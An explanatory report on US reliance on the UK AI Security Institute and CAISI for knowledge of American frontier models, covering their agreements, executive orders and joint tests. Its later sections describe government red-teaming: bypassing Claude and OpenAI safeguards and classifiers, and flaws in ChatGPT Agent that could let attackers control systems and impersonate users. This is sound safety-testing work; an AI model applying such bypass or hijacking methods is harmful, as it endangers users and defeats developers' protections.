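# US government reliance on the UK AI Security Institute and allied testers for knowledge of American frontier models

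## The testing bodies and the kinds of knowledge a government can have about an AI model

American companies build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of these models are tested before public release by two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI shares findings with allied governments and has run some tests jointly with CAISI, so some of what the US government knows about American AI may come from the UK. How much comes from there, and how much its loss would matter to the US government, depends on what each body does and what tests can reveal.

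### AISI and CAISI

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fitted a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI was part of the science department until July 2026, when the government divided up that department's functions and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery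 of Government changes* fact sheet.

AISI tests a broader range of subjects than the word "security" suggests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists five: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. AISI tests models both before and after release. It uses its findings in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and "international counterparts", whom the government does not name. The government promised in February 2025 to test models "open or closed", wherever they came from, and to share the research with allies, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

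The American body also dates from 2023, according to the EA Crux Project, a secondary reference site. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, which stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and partners. The name changed again in autumn 2026, around the time of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. By 12 October the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its company agreements and joint tests from earlier in 2026 use CAISI, still the more familiar name.

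The unit's leadership is less settled than its place on the organisation chart. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the unit in the spring of 2026. By October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior staff to the White House, which a White House official blamed on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

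CAISI's mandate partly overlaps with AISI's. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Autonomous behaviour and human influence, both on the British list, are not named, though "such as" means they could still be included. Because these evaluations are unclassified, they may not be all that Washington knows. CAISI also assesses the AI systems of adversaries, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These jobs have no obvious British equivalent. AISI is a foreign government's testing body, but it does not regulate anyone, which probably makes the partnership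 easier.

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It lost access for 17 days in 2026, after the White House asked companies to hold new models back. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The administration seems content with that arrangement. At the launch of the September 2026 executive order and an accompanying industry accord, the vice president advocated working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In practice, the developer has a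 large say in which model the testers see, in what version, and for how long.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is produced by a training run, a computation that can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The run adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Early adjustments make the model better at predicting text, and later ones make it better at solving problems and following instructions.

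During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights at a particular moment. A checkpoint is already a working model, so staff can question it, test it or use it to write code long before anyone outside the company sees it. This internal use does not require a public product, and a company may keep a strong model in-house permanently.

Before release, the company adds safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Some train the model to refuse, which changes its weights. Others are software outside the model that scans requests and answers or flags suspicious accounts. The company then picks a release candidate and, if it has an agreement with AISI or CAISI, gives that body access for pre-deployment testing. Training may continue during the testing, so the released version may differ slightly from the one tested.

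A government that first learns of a model through pre-deployment testing has missed the training run and possibly months of internal use. CAISI has begun to take an interest in those earlier stages. After the unit's latest name change, NIST announced key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These practices are advice to companies and do not give the government information about any particular training run.

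### Four kinds of knowledge

One thing a government may want to know is that a training run is under way and how large it is. The usual measure of size is the number of arithmetic operations. For the text-prediction stage, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. An analyst can also work from the hardware. If 100,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and finish the training run in about 35 days. Either way, the analyst needs facts from outside the model, whether the company's own figures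 or evidence about chips and electricity. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies, for a time, to report their largest runs.

Testers spend much of their effort on a separate question, which is what the model can do. They give it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or planning a laboratory procedure, and record how far it gets. Success is strong evidence of a capability, but failure is weaker evidence of its absence, because the testers may have phrased the task badly, allowed too few attempts or lacked the right software tools. The results are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities.

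Testers also try to get round a model's safeguards to learn how well they hold, but a run of failed attacks proves less than it seems to. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence (the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). A 1 per cent success rate is high for a model with millions of users. The formula also does not account for real attackers adapting to what they see.

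The last kind of knowledge is how the company uses the model internally: how many copies run, on which tasks, with what permissions, and how much of the output people check. Questioning the model will not reliably reveal these facts, so a head of government who wants to know them has to ask the company. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human participation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to his conversations with AISI and with the leaders of AI companies. He had telephoned or met two of those leaders that weekend and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research.

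A government can have one of these kinds of knowledge about a model without the others, as an invented case shows. A company finishes training a model in January. From February, its engineers run thousands of copies to write code for the next model. In June, AISI gets two weeks with the January model, finds that it can break into a simulated company network, and gets past its safeguards after several days of trying. AISI shares all of this with Washington, so American officials know a good deal about what the model can do and something about its safeguards. They do not know how large the January training run was, what the thousands of copies have been doing since February, or that the half-trained successor is already stronger. If they had instead monitored the company's electricity use, they would have known that it was running a very large computation, but not whether the resulting model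 could hack anything.

### Forms of access

What a tester learns depends heavily on the access the company gives. The most basic access is through the ordinary interface, where customers send requests and receive answers. This is the right setting for testing safeguards, since the tester meets the same refusals and filters as the public. It can mislead testers about capabilities, because a model that declines to write an attack program may be unable to write one, or may be very good at it and well trained to refuse.

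To let testers measure a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards, the company can switch off the outer filters or supply a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. Testers can then find out roughly what the model could do for a criminal who got around the safeguards or a thief who stole the weights. But they can't use this version to judge whether the safeguards work, so a body that tests both capabilities and safeguards, as AISI does, also needs the version with the safeguards in place.

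Documentation covers what testers cannot learn from the model itself. A company can give them the size of the training run, the results of its own tests, and records of how staff use the model. Unless testers can inspect the company's computers, documents are their main source of information about training runs and internal use. Documentation also requires more trust than any other form of access, because testers can check a document for consistency but usually cannot check it against the company's logs.

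Access to the weights lets a tester learn the most about the model itself. A tester with a copy can run the model on its own machines, train it further to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, examine its internal workings, and repeat a test a year later without asking permission. From the weights alone, however, the tester can learn N in the formula above but not D, and so cannot determine how large the training run was or what the company did with the model. Developers of closed models guard their weights closely because anyone who copies them has the product.

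CAISI can examine models from several Chinese developers without asking anybody, because their weights are public, but it needs the developer's help to examine a closed American model. NIST has released assessments of two of these Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute found that both perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. A government with access only to public downloads would therefore still know roughly what frontier models could do in cyber attacks half a year ago. It would miss the most recent half-year of progress, which matters most at the current pace of development.

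### Reliance and dependence

The US government relies on AISI if it gives weight to AISI's findings in its own decisions. It depends on AISI if it could not replace those findings in time once they stopped. Inspect, a software framework that AISI publishes for running evaluations, is a clear case of reliance without dependence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators and several other national institutes use it, including in the United States. If AISI closed, the American users would still have the code. Maintaining it themselves would be inconvenient and cost money, but they would lose little if any knowledge.

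Findings about an unreleased model are harder to replace because they lose value with time. Once a model is on sale, CAISI can test it as any customer would, and may get a version without safeguards if the developer agrees. The phrase "in time" is therefore an important part of the definition. A result that arrives three weeks after release may be scientifically identical to one that arrives the week before release, but useless to an official who had to decide whether to warn hospitals and power companies.

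British testing is also useful where CAISI tests the same model for the same thing. Suppose each body has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if CAISI tests alone. The benefit shrinks as the two bodies share more methods and software, because they become more likely to make the same errors. Where their tests overlap, losing AISI would make Washington less confident in what it already believed, which is a real loss but a different one from never hearing of the danger.

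The evidence needs to show what the US government would not know if British testing stopped. An alarming AISI finding about an American model shows dependence only if CAISI and the rest of the US government lacked it and could not have produced it soon enough, and if it reached someone in Washington while there was still a decision to make. Published test reports often show what AISI found, and sometimes what CAISI found, but the two governments mostly do not disclose whether a British result reached an American official in time to change anything.

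## What the agreements and orders promise on access and sharing

The two governments have published some of the terms under which British findings could reach American officials. The earliest are in a memorandum of understanding signed on 1 April 2024 by Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary. Such a memorandum records what the governments intend to do and is not normally legally binding.

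### The 2024 partnership

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which summarises the memorandum, the two institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
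- share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national laws, regulations and contracts

Donelan described the plans to MPs two weeks later in a written statement (UK Parliament, 2024), and the US Department of Commerce also announced the joint test. Both governments specified a publicly accessible model. Such a test can improve the testers' methods, but it gives no warning about unreleased models. The institutes tested unreleased models together within the year, which was more than the text had promised.

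The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* may overstate the agreement on model access. The one-sentence notice lists joint tests, shared research and staff transfers, and adds that the institutes will "share model access". The government's summary has no such item, and one sentence is weak evidence for such a valuable promise. The notice may be loosely paraphrasing the pledge to share information, or the summary, which covers only "key elements", may have left the point out.

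It is also unclear what sharing access would involve. If American staff could use a model through AISI's account, the US government might see models that no company had shown it. If each institute got its own access from the developer and they then shared their findings, the US government would gain a second opinion on a model it could already test. AISI would almost certainly need the developer's consent to let American staff use its account, because the developer decides who gets access.

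"Contracts" is the most important word in the summary for what Washington could learn, because the memorandum's pledge to share information is subject to them. Whether British results may go to Washington therefore depends on AISI's contracts with developers. Suppose a developer lends AISI an unreleased model under a contract that lets AISI report its results only to the developer and to British ministers, and AISI finds that the model can break into hospital networks. Despite the memorandum, AISI would not be free to tell the Americans. It could ask the developer for permission, or the developer could tell Washington itself, but either would take time. If the contract had named the American institute as a permitted recipient, AISI could have sent the finding the same afternoon.

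### The Technology Prosperity Deal

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a much wider agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and AISI, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The agreement's text shows more evidence of refocusing than of strengthening. The partnership is one item in a long list of joint projects in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, and that item omits several of the 2024 commitments.

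| Subject | April 2024 memorandum | September 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | No specific commitment |
| Sharing information | Across all activities, subject to laws, regulations and contracts | No specific commitment |
| Access to models | In AISI's notice, but not in the government's summary | No specific commitment |
| Knowledge of advanced models | Joint technical research | "Improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" |
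| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |
| Measurement and standards | A shared approach to evaluations, and work with other governments on standards | Best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards |

The deal's phrase "improving understanding" could cover a joint test of an unreleased model, a weekly exchange of results, or just a seminar. So the deal did not renew the 2024 terms on testing and sharing, but it did not cancel them either, since the two governments wrote that it would not affect "any existing agreements" between them. The 2024 memorandum therefore presumably still stands, although, read strictly, "agreements" might not include a memorandum of understanding.

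The 2025 deal is also weak because it creates no legal obligations, commits no money, and lets either government leave by written notice. It was to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. In December 2025 British officials confirmed that the United States had paused the 2025 deal. Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports had frustrated American officials, according to a New York Times report cited in ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, tied the deal's revival to progress in the wider trade talks (TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*).

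Talks restarted in February 2026. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial by late October, with the two sides stuck on the tax and the online safety rules. These disputes have nothing to do with testing AI models. CAISI and AISI ran joint tests in 2026, so their work evidently did not wait for the deal. The pause may have held back less visible cooperation, such as staff exchanges.

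### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American institute in August 2024. NIST announced that the institute would receive access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", but did not specify a minimum number of days. It added that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies in close collaboration with its British partner. This is the clearest public sign that OpenAI and Anthropic expected the two governments' testers to discuss their models, but it is not permission to exchange full results. The institutes could have tested under separate contracts and met the developers together without giving each other their data.

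CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. NIST again announced them without publishing the contracts, so outsiders know that the agreements cover national security testing before release, but not how long CAISI has access to a model or with whom it may share what it learns.

The British contracts are no more public. AISI has had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). In 2025 the British government published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. These mention cooperation with AISI, but they are mostly about AI in public services and the wider economy, and they are not testing contracts. The terms that would settle what AISI can access and share, such as the length of access, the confidentiality rules and the list of permitted recipients, remain private.

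Those confidentiality rules are probably strict, because an unreleased model's abilities are commercially sensitive and a description of how testers beat its safeguards is close to instructions for doing it again. A developer that has already given CAISI the same model probably loses little by letting AISI share its results with CAISI, but CAISI needs them least in that case. The results would be most valuable when AISI has a model that CAISI has not seen, which is also when the developer has the most reason to object. Google DeepMind may have been in that position before its 2026 agreement with CAISI.

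AISI has little leverage in negotiating any of this, because ministers set it up inside a government department without an Act of Parliament giving it the power to require anyone to produce anything. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but AISI still had no power to compel them when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI, Britain could not order them to provide access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes instead, according to a Telegraph report that Butcher relays.

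Parliament could pass a new law forbidding companies to sell untested models in Britain, and most would probably comply to keep the market. But it would be much harder to make a Californian company hand over a model that it uses only in California. AISI therefore cannot guarantee the US government a supply of findings about American models, even if it is willing to share them.

### Executive Order 14409

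On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the intelligence agencies a leading role in testing American models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, makes that determination after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency.

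The order does not mention CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent department only a consultative role, through the director of NIST, and that role was added late. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists the commerce secretary's inclusion in the consultations as one of two notable changes from a draft that Trump had rejected in May. CAISI is AISI's usual partner, so if AISI tells it that a model is unusually good at hacking, CAISI still has to pass the finding to the NSA. The NSA also has a British partner, the signals agency GCHQ, with which it has exchanged intelligence since the 1940s. A British finding about cyber attacks could reach the NSA through GCHQ, a route that no agreement between the testing bodies would show.

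The order also provides for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the threshold
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days of government access run back from the model's release to trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the period in its opening paragraph as 30 days before deployment, though its detailed summary follows the order's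 wording. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed three would also be within the terms. The May draft had a maximum of 90 days, according to BGR, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

It is unclear whether AISI could be one of the order's "other trusted partners". The order does not mention foreign governments. It describes the partners' early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests banks, hospitals and power companies more than a foreign testing body. If AISI does count as a partner, a developer that follows the sequence would show it the model only after the US government's turn, and the US government would have a say in whether AISI was chosen. If AISI does not count, the order does not stop a developer from giving it the model on the same day as the NSA. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence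 think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as exclusive access for the US government before everyone else, which the order's wording allows but does not require.

The government's access is also subject to rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, meant to protect the developer. These rules could restrict what American officials tell their British colleagues, but they do not restrict what AISI tells the US government about a model that AISI obtained separately. The order therefore has little formal effect on what Britain shares with the United States, but in practice it could delay or reduce that sharing. If AISI sees a model later than the NSA, its results reach the US government later, and British officials may share less if they get nothing in return.

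The framework leaves large gaps in what the government learns about models. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order also doesn't call for developers to disclose the size of a training run or how they use a model internally. Its most promising phrase for disclosure is "under development", because a developer that asks about an unfinished model tells the government that the model exists, perhaps months before release, though the developer chooses whether and when to ask.

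Trump stated in the order that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing or preclearance system, but events that summer made participation look less optional. Conner (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that saw this happen may treat White House requests almost as instructions, including requests about whom to show a model abroad.

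### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests are voluntary and measure models' offensive cyber capabilities, which was already clear from the order. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

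Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prohibits sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question would directly affect AISI. If the framework doesn't address foreign sharing, each developer would be free to decide. If it requires developers to wait until American agencies have finished, AISI would get access late. If it bars foreign access to covered models before release, AISI would have nothing to report on the models that matter most for cyber security until they were released.

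The events of September and October offer some evidence about which of these possibilities is right. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had completed their reviews, and AISI's access later returned. If the framework had already contained a complete bar, the White House would have had less need to ask, and restoring access would have meant changing the framework or making an exception. The wording of the request fits better with a rule about the order of access, or with a framework that had no clause on foreign governments and that officials supplemented with a request when the issue came up. A complete bar seems the least likely of the three, but this is an inference from what officials did, and they may have been improvising.

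The answer would settle only part of the matter, because access to models and access to test results are separate questions. If the framework kept covered models from AISI, American officials might still be free to send it a summary of the NSA's findings. Even if AISI could have every model, the developers' contracts could still stop it from telling CAISI what it learned. Conner's question about who has seen the framework also matters here, because if British officials have not seen it, they are negotiating for access without knowing what the developers have agreed with Washington.

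### The White House accord

The administration did publish its next agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, while AISI's access was suspended. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

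*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

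The published accounts of these terms don't mention foreign testers. AISI might qualify as an external evaluator, since it is independent of the companies and already tests safeguards. But an evaluator under the accord has to judge whether a company's internal controls work, which would require much more than temporary access to a model, so a commercial audit firm seems a more likely choice.

The evaluator's report goes to the board, wherever the evaluator comes from. Mascellino describes no duty to send it to CAISI, the NSA or any other part of the government. The accord could therefore produce knowledge about training that tests of finished models miss, but leave it inside the company. An official who knew that such a report existed could at least ask for it.

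The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

### Evidence that a result reached Washington

These texts cannot show whether AISI passed any particular result to the US government. That would take dated correspondence, minutes or sworn testimony. The 2024 memorandum records an intention to share, and the contracts, if they were public, would show what was allowed. For a British finding to affect an American decision, the developer's contract has to permit the transfer, someone at AISI has to send the finding, and someone at CAISI or another agency has to read it and take it to the responsible official before the decision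 is made.

The lack of a clause proves just as little, because officials can talk by phone, exchanged staff can carry knowledge home without a document, and GCHQ can brief the NSA. A pledge to share information "across the breadth of their activities" is consistent with either a steady supply of results on unreleased models or mostly advice about software and test design. A test that both institutes ran and published together is much better evidence, because both must have known the results.

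## What the joint British and American tests found

British and American government testers published joint work on two American models in 2024, on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, and on a Chinese model in July 2026. Before any of this joint work, in June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute, which signed its own agreement with Anthropic only that August. The US government probably learned things from that test that it could not yet have found out itself. Both governments had access to the models in the joint work, so the British contribution is harder to separate.

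### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024 the British institute and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, received early access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and to o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests of the same abilities, but not of safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

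MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Sonnet exercise "parallel" testing, which describes it better than "joint". In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they used the same basic method to let models operate software tools and worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. But each institute chose its own tasks and reported its own scores.

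| Tasks | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet (best comparison model) | o1 (best comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, apprentice level | AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
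| General reasoning | AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

A model passes a hacking task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. AISI defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. In the machine learning tests, a score of 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent means matching the best human result.

Most of the gaps between the models' scores are too small to mean much. On the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. At AISI's apprentice level, Sonnet solved five of 14 tasks and its predecessor solved four. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, almost twice Sonnet's lead.

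The two institutes' hacking tests ranked o1 differently. CAISI found that o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. AISI found that o1 did somewhat worse than Sonnet on the British tasks. An official who saw only the American scores might have thought that o1 was better at hacking in general. With both sets of scores, o1 looked more like a model that was about average at hacking but unusually good at cryptography puzzles, which is roughly what the institutes concluded.

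The British evidence for this is weak, though. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives the model's score on apprentice tasks as 46 per cent in the summary but 36 per cent in the detailed results. Sonnet scored 36 per cent at that level in November and 46 per cent in December on nearly the same tasks, a change as large as the supposed gap between the two models. American scores also changed between tests. Sonnet got 57 per cent for machine learning in November, but in December, after CAISI had changed the number and length of the attempts, no comparison model, including Sonnet, got more than 49 per cent.

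AISI's tests gave the US government some things that its own tests lacked. CAISI took its tasks from public collections, whose answers may have been in the models' training data. Of AISI's 47 hacking tasks, 32 were private ones written by its staff and outside experts. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks, which would fit with its having memorised some public answers, but AISI considered the comparison highly uncertain. AISI's experts also helped Sonnet with three hacking tasks it had failed alone, to see how much human help it needed, and it still could not complete them. AISI's software and reasoning tests were less distinctly British, since it had adapted just over half of those groups of tasks from METR, an American non-profit evaluator.

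The American tests alone were enough to show that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. CAISI got round them in most cases with publicly known attacks. AISI reached the same conclusion using both public and private attacks, and also found that an attack it had prepared for the older Sonnet still worked on the new one.

AISI may have contributed most in biology, but it published none of its biology findings on either model. CAISI asked the models multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Sonnet mostly scored below human experts, though slightly above them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools, and o1 did about as well as the comparison models. CAISI did not test Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons. If AISI did, its results would have been more useful to the US government than any score in the table. American staff may well have seen them,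 since the institutes discussed their findings with each other, but there is no public confirmation.

The American results also depended partly on British work, because CAISI ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. The shared software and methods could have led both institutes to underrate o1, because the early version of the model they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both adapted their software to compensate, but warned that a version better optimised for tool use might score higher.

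The o1 test also gives a rare view of who in the US government worked with the results. Experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of o1's attempts at the American hacking challenges and gave opinions on its strengths and limitations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. American intelligence staff therefore had detailed evidence about an OpenAI model from CAISI's own tests, but it is not clear that they saw AISI's.

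Both institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release, but neither said whether the models were safe to release. They had only a short time with the models and spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a human expert. They expected real users, with more time, to get better results from them.

### Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 the institutes spent months looking for weaknesses in the two companies' safeguards while the companies repaired them. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that CAISI tested the security of one OpenAI product and AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

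The product was ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then got past the product's other protections in about half of its attempts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

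AISI's project began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of the models with certain guardrails removed
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger

OpenAI also switched off selected protections, including account bans, so that AISI could test other parts of the system separately. The teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its monitoring systems. OpenAI did not say how long these changes took.

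By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked across many kinds of harmful request now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. AISI had help that real attackers would not have, so some of the flaws it found would have been very hard for them to discover.

The US government would have known about the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent without any British help. But it might have learned of the biological findings from AISI, since CAISI has published no similar work on OpenAI's biological safeguards from that summer. OpenAI did not disclose whether AISI's reports went to CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's research as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". That suggests the two bodies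 shared some results, but it could mean little more than that they coordinated their projects.

The two governments' work is harder to separate in Anthropic's account. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The classifiers are filters that detect and block attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic gave the institutes models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

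The testers found several ways past the filters. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. Anthropic attributed the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without saying which government they worked for, and gave no repair times. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI found the most serious flaw itself, heard about it from AISI, or heard only from Anthropic.

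The testers learned a great deal about safeguards from this access, but probably little about how the companies had trained the models. CyberScoop reports that the companies also shared training data, but this is probably a mistake. Neither company lists it, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions only "non-public tooling and safeguard details" alongside access to the models.

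### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later the two institutes published an assessment of its hacking abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable at hacking among models whose weights anyone can download.

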